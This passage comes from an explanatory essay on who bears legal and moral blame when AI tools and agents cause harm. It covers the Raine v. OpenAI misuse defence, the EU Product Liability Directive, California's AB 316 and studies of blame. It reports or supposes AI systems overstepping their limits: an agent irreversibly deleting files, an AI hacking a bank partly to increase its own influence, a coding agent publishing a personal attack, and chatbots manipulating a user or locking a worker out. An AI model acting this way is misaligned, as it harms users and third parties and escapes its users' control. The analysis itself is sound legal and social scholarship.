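The user might be partly to blame for what they did before there was any output to check. Schwartz relied on a general-purpose chatbot when he could have used a legal research service, and he could have asked for a link to each decision. On this view, an invented citation is the user's error because a better model or a better prompt would have prevented it.

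Holding users responsible for the output is partly justified. Experienced users get better results, and someone who has seen a tool invent sources and keeps using it the same way has less excuse each time. The prompt can also be at fault, as when a lawyer asks for cases on airline injuries without naming the country and gets real decisions from the wrong one.

However, users have little information to help them choose a model. Pandit and colleagues found no accuracy figures in any of the six companies' terms, although some companies publish technical reports elsewhere. Since all six can change the service without notice, a careful choice may also go out of date, as it did for researchers who moved to Google Sheets to protect their gene names. Paying for a specialist product did not prevent errors either, at least at first. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) found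 that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters made false or unsupported claims in answering between 17 and 33 percent of test questions. Those products have since changed, but a lawyer who chose one at the time made a sensible choice.

Writing good prompts is also harder for beginners than it looks. For *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues watched ten people without AI expertise try to improve a chatbot by changing its instructions. They tended to draw general conclusions from a single success or failure, and expected the chatbot to follow instructions as a person would. The study was small and the model is long out of date. Newer models need less careful wording, so the prompt is less likely to explain an error.

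The evidence that people struggle to recognise wrong answers is stronger. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. Anthropic warns of the same problem in its terms, where users acknowledge that inaccurate outputs may "appear accurate because of their level of detail or specificity".

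A general warning of that kind does little to help users identify wrong answers. When Steyvers and colleagues reworded the explanations to reflect how confident the model was, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The company can make that change, but users cannot see the model's confidence unless the product shows it.

Whether a duty to check is fair depends on what the user can check. A novice can compare an agent's summary with the original email, or click on a link to see whether a source exists. But they cannot tell whether a real court decision is still good law, and calling their failure to notice a checking error would blame them for lacking the knowledge they had asked for.

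### The misuse defence in Raine v. OpenAI

A company can also cite its terms of service in its defence after someone has been harmed. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His family sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The claims include wrongful death, product liability and negligence.

OpenAI responded on 25 November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said Raine had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

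OpenAI also pleaded that Raine's misuse, "unforeseeable use" or "improper use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the company cited its terms of use, which require users to follow policies against using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He said OpenAI was accusing Raine of breaking its terms by "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

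If a jury finds that ChatGPT did not contribute to the death, OpenAI is not liable, whatever its terms. The misuse argument matters if the jury finds that ChatGPT did contribute. Outsiders who have read only excerpts of the conversations cannot judge whether it did. Defendants tend to list every defence they might need, since a court may not let them add one later, so the pleading does not show how heavily OpenAI will rely on its terms at trial.

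In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate twelve lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). California Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine's case among them. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous, in part because it reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Bernard and Hendrix report that lawyers filed four more suits in October and expect them to join the group. Late in 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. The court has apparently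 not yet ruled on the misuse defence.

### Why a forbidden use can be foreseeable

A user who breaks a term of service may still be using the product in a way its maker could foresee, because foreseeability depends on what the maker could expect users to do, not on what they agreed to do. Speeding is illegal, but carmakers know that people speed, and they design seat belts and airbags for crashes at speeds above the limit.

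A ban can even be evidence that the maker foresaw the use, since companies seldom forbid uses they haven't thought of. In its rules for Copilot, for example, Microsoft tells users not to use it to harm themselves. The help messages that OpenAI cites in its defence are also evidence of foresight. If ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, OpenAI must have expected some users to be in danger and prepared the system to respond. The messages may support OpenAI's claim that it took care, but they undermine the claim that the use was unforeseeable.

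In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The estimate came after Raine's death, so it does not prove what OpenAI knew at the time, but it suggests that such conversations were common enough for a company to anticipate.

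California's standard jury instruction on the product misuse defence requires the maker to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable, and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. A user's breach of the terms is relevant to whether the maker has met that standard, but is not decisive.

Even if the use was foreseeable, the user's conduct can reduce an award under comparative fault. The terms are most persuasive when an adult understood a specific restriction and deliberately evaded it, such as by tricking a chatbot into helping with a fraud. They are much less persuasive against a teenager in distress. The law judges a minor's care by what is reasonable for someone of that age, and a person in a suicidal crisis may be the least able to follow a contract's rules. OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13 with a parent's permission, so it has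 to design for teenagers, including those who are unwell.

Carrier Management reports that after the family sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and alerts for parents when it determines that a teenager may be in distress. An alert can reach a parent even if the teenager has never read the terms of use, though these measures, like Amazon's peer review, do not prove earlier carelessness.

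## New liability rules in the European Union and California

A company whose AI product has caused harm can try to shift responsibility to the user, often through its terms of service, or to the AI itself. A new European Union law stops companies from using their terms to avoid paying people harmed by defective products. A California law in force since January 2026 stops defendants from arguing in their defense that the AI acted on its own.

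Suppose a lecturer in Zagreb subscribes to a newly released AI agent in January 2027 and asks it to delete the duplicates on a home laptop. The agent assumes that files with the same name are duplicates. Cameras often restart their numbering, so the laptop holds many different pictures called IMG_0001, and the agent permanently deletes 3,000 family photographs. It also deletes several years of lecture notes, because each year's folder has a file called "Week 1". A competent human assistant would have opened a few files first, so this is an interpretation error.

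### When and where the Directive applies

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It makes manufacturers strictly liable to people, but not to companies, for certain kinds of harm from defective products. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave a date one day later, and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it.

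Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that agents already on sale stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones. Unless product safety law sets another test, a change counts as substantial under Article 4(18) of the Directive only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a hazard, changes the nature of a hazard or raises the risk. An update that lets a file-reading agent delete files might well qualify. It is harder to say whether putting a new model behind the same agent would, and companies release new models often.

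EU member states must pass national laws to put a directive into effect. By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

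These delays matter because a person generally cannot sue a company under a directive alone. In a state that misses the deadline, courts must apply the older national law and interpret it in line with the Directive as far as they can.

### Software as a product that can be defective

Article 4(1) of the Directive includes software in the definition of a product. According to the recitals, the introductory notes that help courts interpret the articles, this applies whether the software runs on the user's device or in the cloud. A company that puts its own name on an agent counts as a manufacturer even if another company built it. The Directive does not cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

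The recitals also state that information is not a product. So the company could argue that information caused the harm if the agent had only listed the photographs as duplicates and the lecturer had then deleted them. The lecturer could reply that the software producing the list was defective. The company would find it much harder to blame information if the agent had deleted the files itself.

Under Article 7 of the Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public at large is entitled to expect, whatever this lecturer expected, or less safe than the law requires. An agent might fail this test by destroying the only copies of files, but not merely by overlooking half the duplicates, because the test concerns safety rather than how well the product works.

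One misreading would not necessarily prove a defect. The company could point out that any system that infers what people want will sometimes be wrong, and that Article 7(3) prevents a court from calling a product defective merely because a better one exists. The lecturer's best reply would be that the agent should have been designed to compare the contents of two files before deleting one, which is a simple and long-established precaution, and to move files to the trash, which would have made the mistake reversible. A court could require such safeguards without requiring the agent to understand every request.

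Under Recital 32 of the Directive, a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm from that behaviour, even if it claims that nobody could have predicted what the AI would do. A company also generally can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the defect came from software still under the company's control. If an update in March taught the agent to rely on file names, the company would be liable for the deletions in April.

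Companies have a defence if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, whatever the company itself knew. The defence looks weak for agents that delete too much, since the incidents of 2026 made the danger public. The Directive lets member states exclude the defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will do so.

### What counts as foreseeable misuse

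Courts must consider a product's "reasonably foreseeable use" under Article 7(2)(b) of the Directive when deciding whether it is defective. Recital 31 extends this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's loss of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. It adds that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

This is close to Norman's view that designers should plan for human error. An instruction in the manual to check every file would not settle whether a file-tidying agent was safe enough for people who approve long lists without reading them.

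The EU's AI Act, a separate law on how companies build and use AI, has its own definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse in Article 3(13): use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have to assess the risks of such misuse. Those duties do not apply yet because a 2026 amendment delayed a core part of the Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

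The reference to other systems is useful because an agent rarely operates in isolation. If the lecturer's photographs sync automatically between laptop and phone, the sync service may repeat the deletion on the phone and destroy what looked like a backup. Under Article 7(2)(d) of the Directive, courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of products that people can be expected to use together.

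The AI Act sets out what risks makers should consider in advance, while the Directive provides compensation after harm has occurred. Under the Directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if its maker broke a mandatory safety rule, such as one in the AI Act, intended to prevent the kind of harm that followed. This presumption is unlikely to help the lecturer, because an agent that tidies files at home is probably not high-risk under the AI Act.

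### What the injured person has to prove

Under strict liability, the lecturer does not have to show that the company was careless. Article 10 of the Directive still requires the lecturer to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, which could be difficult for someone who has seen only a request and an empty folder.

The lecturer can begin by asking the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. Article 9 allows this once the lecturer has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The company can ask for evidence in return, such as the lecturer's backup settings and earlier requests to the agent.

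A court must then presume that the agent was defective if any of these is true:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence the court has ordered.
- The agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. A missing log would count if the law required one.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. Recital 46 gives the example of an exploding glass bottle.

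Under a separate rule, the court must presume a defect if the lecturer shows that one is likely but the claim is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult, even with the disclosed evidence. The same applies to the causal link. The Directive mentions machine learning as a source of such complexity, and the lecturer does not have to explain how the AI works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

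The penalty for withholding evidence partly solves the problem Yao raised, that the company facing the claim often keeps the log. The rule on obvious malfunctions is less certain to help. An agent that wiped the whole disk when asked for the weather would be an obvious malfunction, like the exploding bottle. But the lecturer's agent was asked to delete something, and the company could say it followed a plausible rule for finding duplicates. The rule on complex claims may suit such cases better, though its reach could vary between countries. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make the rule easier to use, and that the Directive does not expressly allow this variation.

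The lecturer does not have to work out whose software misread the request. If one company sells the agent and another supplies a defective model inside it, Article 12 makes each liable for the full loss, and they can settle their shares between themselves. That would spare a consumer a dispute like the one PocketOS had with its suppliers.

### The user's share of the fault

Under Article 13(2) of the Directive, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's fault contributed to the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

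The company would probably argue that the lecturer should have kept a backup, but this argument is weaker if the lecturer thought the synced phone was a backup. The company might also point to an approval prompt. If the prompt read "Delete 3,412 duplicates?", clicking yes would show only that the lecturer wanted to delete duplicates. If it displayed two obviously different pictures side by side, clicking yes would be a checking error by the lecturer.

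Foreseeable carelessness can therefore help to show that the agent was defective, because a safe design would have allowed for it, but it can still reduce the careless person's compensation.

Under Article 13(1), a manufacturer may not pay an injured person less on the grounds that a third party also contributed to the damage. If this rule had applied in Benavides v. Tesla and the court had found the car defective, Tesla would have owed the victims all of the roughly $129 million in compensation instead of a third. Tesla could then have tried to recover George McGee's share from him, but it would have borne the risk that he could not pay, instead of the victims.

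Article 15 prevents a contract from limiting or excluding the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. A clause making users responsible for everything an agent does would not defeat the lecturer's claim, and a $100 liability cap would not apply to it. But if the terms included a clear, specific warning about deletions and the lecturer ignored it, the company could use that as evidence for a larger reduction.

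### Family photographs, lecture notes and a wrong booking

The lecturer can claim for the photographs but not for the notes, because Article 6(1)(c) of the Directive covers the destruction or corruption only of data "not used for professional purposes". The agent made the same error with both sets of files, and the notes may have taken far longer to produce. For the notes, the lecturer has to rely on the contract with the company or on other national liability rules.

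The exclusion is broader for data than for physical property. The Directive excludes physical property only if it is used exclusively for work, so it covers a laptop that someone uses for both work and family life. It excludes data if a person uses it professionally at all, even if they also use it privately.

Now suppose the lecturer asks the same agent to book a flight to San Jose, California, and it buys a non-refundable €900 ticket to San José, Costa Rica. The lecturer has lost money, but nobody has been injured and no property or data has been damaged or lost. Recital 24 calls this pure economic loss, which does not trigger liability under the Directive. Sebastian Heyneman's bill for the Davos sponsorship would be excluded for the same reason.

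| What the agent did | Covered by the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Deleted family photographs | Yes, as private data |
| Deleted lecture notes | No, as data used for work |
| Deleted holiday pictures that the lecturer also showed in class | No, because of the professional use |
| Ruined a laptop used for both work and family | Yes, as mixed-use property |
| Bought a ticket to the wrong city | No, as a purely financial loss |

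Even for the photographs, compensation could be small. The Directive covers material losses, including the cost of recovering the files. If a data recovery firm charged €400, the lecturer could claim that amount, less any reduction for fault. The Directive sets no minimum claim, whereas under the old rules claimants had to bear the first €500 of property damage. But if the photographs are permanently lost, there is no cost of restoring them to claim, and family photographs have almost no market value.

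The lecturer's main loss is sentimental, and the Directive leaves compensation for such non-material losses to national law. Covington (2025), a law firm that tracks the national bills, reports that Germany's draft allows it under general civil-law principles. Those principles mostly limit such compensation to injuries to the person, so a German family might recover little beyond the €400.

Under Recital 20, losing data does not automatically cause a material loss if the victim can get it back at no cost. William Baude restored his deleted files from Dropbox, so he would have had nothing to claim for even if the files had been personal.

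Financial losses may become the most common harm from agents that shop, book and pay, and banks have begun to protect themselves. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. If the agent's maker also disclaims these losses in its terms, the customer may be left with only a claim under consumer law, which is rarely worth taking to court over a €900 ticket.

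### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from asserting as a defense that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law's definition of AI covers systems with varying levels of autonomy that infer from their input how to generate outputs.

According to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly passed the bill by 70 votes to 1. Two advocacy groups, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Organization for Social Media Safety, sponsored it. Its author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, said in 2025 that it would ensure accountability and cited cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide".

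In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Accepting the airline's argument would have left the customer with nobody to claim against.

The word "used" extends the ban beyond AI's makers to businesses that deploy AI and individuals who use it. The coding agent described earlier published a personal attack on a software maintainer. If the maintainer sued the agent's operator in California, the operator could not argue in defense that the agent wrote the attack on its own.

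AB 316 does not make anyone automatically liable, though. The injured person must still establish a claim, for example by proving that the defendant was careless or sold a defective product. According to a later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain available. A defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability or comparative fault. The operator could argue that nobody could have expected a coding agent to attack someone, and could blame the agent's developer.

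The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It may be narrower than it sounds, because a company barred from arguing that "the AI did it" can argue instead that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. A judge would have to decide whether that is a real argument about foreseeability or the forbidden defence in other words. The decision should depend on the evidence. A company that tested its agent on thousands of clean-up tasks without a bad deletion has some evidence that the harm was unforeseeable, while one that only says AI is unpredictable does not. Recital 32 of the EU Directive leaves less room for the argument.

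AB 316 also does not stop a company from blaming the user. Amazon's account of the Kiro outage would not have violated the law, since Amazon attributed the outage to user error and "not AI". OpenAI can still argue in Raine that misuse caused or contributed to the harm. By barring companies from blaming the AI, the law may even give them more reason to blame the user. Whether they succeed will depend on the ordinary rules of causation and comparative fault, under which a jury can consider what the user had a fair chance to prevent.

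### Costs for makers and gaps for victims

The new EU rules put the same strict liability on a one-person software business as on a large manufacturer. Januschewsky, who works in communications in Austria and is about to test an app built with Claude Code, thinks the Directive matters more than the AI Act for small firms that make their own software. He compares their new position to a kettle manufacturer's. A small developer may have no legal department, and one serious injury could cost more than the app will ever earn.

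The Directive offers small software makers some relief. A larger company that builds their software into its own product can agree by contract not to pass the cost of a claim back to them. This does not help a developer who sells directly to the public. Still, a small developer's software can injure someone as badly as a large one's, and the victim is usually even less able to bear the cost than the developer. Insurance is a better answer than an exemption, if insurers offer it at a price small firms can afford.

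Another objection, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce raised in the Tesla appeal, is that companies will pay for careless users. Much of this objection does not apply under the Directive, because the claimant must have been harmed by a defect, and a court can reduce the award to nothing if the claimant was sufficiently at fault. The objection is stronger when someone other than the claimant was careless. A driver's recklessness would not reduce what a carmaker owes an injured pedestrian, so the carmaker may pay for conduct it could only partly influence.

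The Directive excludes work data for the same reason, to avoid too many lawsuits (Recital 22). Companies store vast amounts of data, and a single faulty update could destroy some of it for thousands of customers. But companies cannot claim under the Directive, so the exclusion mainly affects individuals such as freelancers and teachers. Many of them have no more bargaining power against an AI company in their work than they do as consumers.

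Some politicians want another law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by someone's fault, including the fault of businesses that use AI. Stanciuc reports that in a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026, the Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

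The AI Act sets duties for companies but gives the lecturer no way to recover the value of lost notes, so Kokalari's answer does not address what victims need. Under the Product Liability Directive, the maker of a defective AI product will be liable if the product injures someone or wrecks their property, much as the maker of an exploding phone charger is. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, overlooked how much the directive will already do when arguing in the same debate that AI companies should be liable like the charger's maker.

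Harm during testing is a stronger reason for a new law. Van Sparrentak wants one that also covers the development of AI, and Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible before a system goes on sale. Under Article 11 of the Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. If an unreleased model escaped from a test and deleted a stranger's photographs, the company might have that defence, even though the stranger had never asked the AI for anything.

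## An experiment on whom people blame when the AI chooses the means

Under comparative fault, jurors may have to decide how responsible the user was for a harm, and they bring everyday ideas about blame to that decision. Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied those ideas in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, using five experiments about a fictional bank robbery. People blamed the user more than the AI when the user had ordered the crime, but blamed the AI more when the AI had thought of it.

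### Henry Brown asks for money

In the basic story, Henry Brown has ordinary access to a powerful AI that millions of people use. He asks it to "generate money quickly". The AI considers various options, decides hacking is the best, and breaks into hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank. The bank and its clients lose millions of dollars.

Participants rated Henry and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100 for how far each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how far each could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without Henry and without the AI. The ratings for the two do not have to add up to 100, so they are not shares of fault like the 67 and 33 percent in Benavides v. Tesla.

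In the first study, 50 people gave the AI a mean blame rating of 78 and Henry 45. The second study had about 160 participants, and each read one of three versions:

- *Low AI agency.* Henry tells the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at the bank, and it does.
- *Medium AI agency.* Henry asks only for money, and the AI chooses the means, as in the first study.
- *High AI agency.* Henry only tells the AI that he has political projects and wants to fund a campaign. The AI infers that money would increase its own influence in society and hacks the bank for itself.

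| Mean rating | Henry orders the hacking | Henry asks only for money | The AI also sets the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame: Henry | 87 | 50 | 49 |
| Blame: AI | 47 | 74 | 73 |
| Cause: Henry | 82 | 51 | 48 |
| Cause: AI | 62 | 80 | 78 |
| Foresight: Henry | 81 | 42 | 41 |
| Foresight: AI | 52 | 69 | 69 |

When Henry ordered the hacking, participants saw him as the main cause even though the AI carried it out. In earlier experiments with two humans, participants had usually seen the person who carried out the act as more of a cause than the person who ordered it. Carro and Lagnado suggest the results differ because people think an AI has less freedom to refuse than a person does. Still, 47 is a lot of blame for something that followed an order, so participants did not treat the AI as a purely literal system.

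The last two columns are almost identical, which is odd because Henry asked for nothing in the high-agency version but got about as much blame as when he asked for money. Some participants may have chosen the middle of the scale because they were unsure, or given some blame to anyone the story named. The fall from 87 to 50 is therefore more informative than the 50 itself, which does not show that people think a vague request deserves half the blame.

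### Swapped roles, a developer and an AI in two parts

The other three studies each changed the characters and used two versions of the story. In one version a character ordered the hacking, and in the other the character asked only for money.

| Mean blame | Hacking ordered | Only money requested |
|---|---|---|
| AI instructs Henry, who does the hacking | Henry 87, AI 57 | Henry 94, AI 26 |
| Developer added | Henry 88, AI 49, developer 78 | Henry 36, AI 68, developer 82 |
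| AI split into two parts | Henry 93, language model 48, tool 50 | Henry 28, language model 70, tool 79 |

When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, people blamed the human more than they had blamed an AI for doing the same thing. A human who asked only for money received a blame rating of 50, compared with 26 for an AI. A human who chose to rob a bank in response received 94, compared with 74 for an AI. When the order was explicit, the human received 87 whether he gave it or carried it out.

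The fourth study added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer had found before release that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had not done enough security testing, and Henry went grocery shopping while the AI worked. William Baude was similarly away, at lunch, when Claude deleted his syllabus. The developer in the story expected users to watch the AI continuously, yet blame for Henry fell from 50 to 36, and blame for the AI hardly changed. The story added the developer and the shopping trip together, so we can't tell how leaving the AI alone would by itself have affected Henry's rating.

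Learning about the developer did not reduce how much participants blamed Henry when he had ordered the hacking, even though they thought the losses would have been fairly likely without him (59 out of 100, compared with about 24 in the second study), perhaps because someone else could have given the same order. Their judgment seems right, since a burglar is no less guilty because someone else might have committed the same burglary.

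In the fifth study, the story described the AI as a language model that interpreted the request and planned the steps, and a tool that carried them out. When Henry had asked only for money, his blame dropped from 50 to 28, even though his actions were the same as before. Carro and Lagnado think people spread responsibility over the parts they can see. If so, a lawyer could make a user look less guilty by describing the agent as several components, and a company could make the user look more guilty by calling the whole agent a tool. Participants blamed the tool slightly more than the language model, even though the language model had misread the request and the tool had acted on that misreading.

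These comparisons with the second study are weaker evidence than those within it. Carro and Lagnado recruited a new group for each study instead of assigning people to the different casts at random, and the later groups were on average about eight years older. The fall in Henry's blame after the developer appeared was only just statistically significant. The effect of splitting the AI was larger and less likely to be due to chance.

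### A criminal choice is not a misreading

The design's main weakness is that the AI's freedom and its wrongdoing changed together. Henry wants a crime in the low-agency version and the AI obeys, whereas in the medium version he wants money and the AI chooses the crime. Participants who ignored autonomy and considered only who had decided to rob a bank would have given much the same ratings. The wording pushed them the same way, because the story calls Henry "a malicious user" in the low-agency version and just "a user" in the medium one. Carro and Lagnado themselves cite both intention and autonomy in their explanation.

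A better test would have nobody intending harm. One user could tell an agent to delete every file that shares a name with another, and lose family photographs. Another could ask it to delete duplicates, and lose the same photographs because the agent decided that files with the same name are duplicates. If people blamed the second user less, autonomy would be a good explanation. The study didn't test such a case, although most losses that users and companies argue about are of this kind.

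Robbing a bank is also an unusually clear interpretation error, since no competent human assistant would read "generate money quickly" that way. When the agent's reading is understandable, people might put more of the blame on the request, or less blame on everyone.

The participants were English speakers from the UK and the US, recruited through an online panel to judge fictional cases. They had nothing at stake and could blame the AI without deciding who should pay, whereas mock jurors may have to make that decision when the AI cannot be sued.

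### Blaming computers before AI agents

Researchers were already asking in the 1990s whether people blame computers. In *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science students about two errors, one in which a computer gave a cancer patient too much radiation and one in which a computer rejected a qualified job applicant. On average, 21 percent of the students blamed the computer. It made no significant difference whether the radiation machine ran by itself, under a hospital orderly or under the patient's doctor.

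When the students blamed a computer, 96 percent of their reasons referred to its part in causing the harm. When they blamed people, 80 percent of their reasons referred to a failure to meet a reasonable standard, such as negligence. Blaming the computer was therefore more like blaming a burst pipe for a flood than blaming the plumber. If Carro and Lagnado's participants thought in the same way, the figures of 74 for the AI and 50 for Henry do not measure quite the same thing. But in the first bank study, 26 percent of participants' explanations mentioned intent or foresight, so some people may now judge an AI by standards they once applied only to humans.

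In *Are Computers Scapegoats?* (1998), Youngme Moon and Clifford Nass tested people who had themselves worked with a computer for self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for success and blame others for failure. People were less inclined to blame the computer for a failure, and more willing to credit it with a success, when its "personality" resembled their own.

A later experiment, *Are interface agents scapegoats?* (2007), involved 202 users of Microsoft Office and its built-in assistants. People did not always take credit for success or blame the assistant for failure, but the more autonomous the assistant was, the more they blamed it for failures. Because these failures were not crimes, the result supports Carro and Lagnado's view that autonomy itself attracts blame, though the assistants did far less than a modern agent.

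### When the person and the machine both err

A study of automated cars seems to contradict the bank experiment. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described cars with a main driver and a second driver who monitors the first and can take over. Either could be a human or a machine.

In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver steered into a pedestrian. Participants blamed the second driver, whether it was a human or a machine. In other stories, the main driver stayed on course towards a pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both had erred. Participants then held the human more responsible than the machine, by about 17 points out of 100 in the first study.

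The size of that difference is uncertain. It was about 11 points when 375 people read stories laid out as newspaper articles, but only 2.6 points when the researchers repeated that study with 2,000 people chosen to represent the US population. The direction was the same in all five studies, but the result from the national sample is the best guide to the general public.

Awad and colleagues warn that juries may be too lenient with carmakers when both driver and car make mistakes, leaving the companies little reason to improve their designs. A gap of 2.6 points is weak evidence for this. The jury in Benavides assigned George McGee twice as much fault as Tesla, but it also ordered the company to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

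The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. When only one party does something wrong, people mostly blame that party, such as the AI that decided to rob a bank or the driver who swerved. When both do something comparably wrong, people tend to blame the human more, as they did when Henry ordered the robbery and the AI carried it out, and when driver and car both failed to avoid a pedestrian. Henry's shopping trip was a much smaller fault than a bank robbery, which would explain why he still got less blame than the AI.

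So in a dispute over user error, a company has good reason to look for something the user did wrong. When an agent deletes the wrong files, people may blame only the agent until someone mentions that the user had no backup. The Reddit users who criticised the developer after Claude Code deleted 48,000 files reacted in much this way.

### Why didn't the user walk away?

Some people also blame users for staying in a conversation that has gone wrong. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 people and showed them invented chats in which an AI behaved badly. In one, the AI proposed a coin toss, with the user to donate to an AI welfare charity if they lost, and the AI won three times in a row. Most interviewees thought the AI had behaved badly, but some found it silly that the user kept playing.

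For each of the seven chats, some interviewees blamed the human. One said, "You can always just walk away". Others thought the person had written a poor prompt or should have switched to another AI, and some blamed the programmer. There were too few interviews to show how common each view is.

These interviewees were hard on users, although Henry got less blame than the AI for his vague request. The users in the chats could see the AI misbehaving and carried on, while Henry had no sign of trouble before the bank lost its money. Carrying on like this is close to a checking error, because the user has a fair chance to notice the problem and stop.

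The criticism is less fair when leaving would not help. In another chat, an AI blocked a worker's access to everything except work for 48 hours. Many interviewees said they would walk away, but that would not have unlocked the computer. The founder of PocketOS also could not have walked away from a deletion that took nine seconds. Observers seem to overestimate how much control the user has.

### Users who blame themselves

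Many users judge themselves as harshly. In *My Fault, Not the Machine's*, Biswas, Omogbai Oluwaseun and Murray (2025) surveyed 630 users of generative AI about errors in AI-assisted work, and 66.4 percent said they were primarily at fault. Biswas and colleagues conclude that users are taking responsibility as the final judges of their own work.

It is reasonable to expect people to answer for the reports they hand in, as the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* had to. But the survey is poor evidence that people check carefully. On five-point scales, users averaged 3.65 for how often they critically evaluated outputs and 2.54 for how often they accepted them unchanged. The second average is near the middle of the scale, too high to mean "rarely", and people tend to overstate their own diligence. Accepting blame for an uncorrected error in a report is also different from accepting blame when an agent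 deletes a folder.

Two experiments with an app for identifying mushrooms provide better evidence on innocent errors. In *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, Leichtmann, Mara and colleagues (2024) had people use the app to decide which mushrooms in photographs were edible. They then asked participants to imagine trusting a wrong answer and giving a poisonous mushroom to a friend, who became ill.

In the first experiment, with 410 people, participants blamed themselves more than the AI, at about 5.4 and 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7. In the second, with 501 people, they blamed themselves and the AI almost equally, at 4.7 and 4.6, followed by the developers at 4.3 and the friend at 3.7. The friend in the second story was a mushroom enthusiast, so participants may have felt that he could have checked too. People who thought they could have spotted the error blamed themselves more, as expected for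 a checking error, but the link was weak.

Nobody intended harm in the mushroom story, and the user was blamed no less than the AI. This suggests that the AI's crime accounts for much of Henry's lower rating. However, the mushroom app only gave advice and the user made the final decision, so the experiment does not show whom people would blame if an AI acted by itself on an innocent misreading.

Sincere self-blame can still be a poor guide to prevention, as it was for the electrical workers in Norman's account. A user who says "I should have checked" after approving an unreadable command may be making the same mistake.

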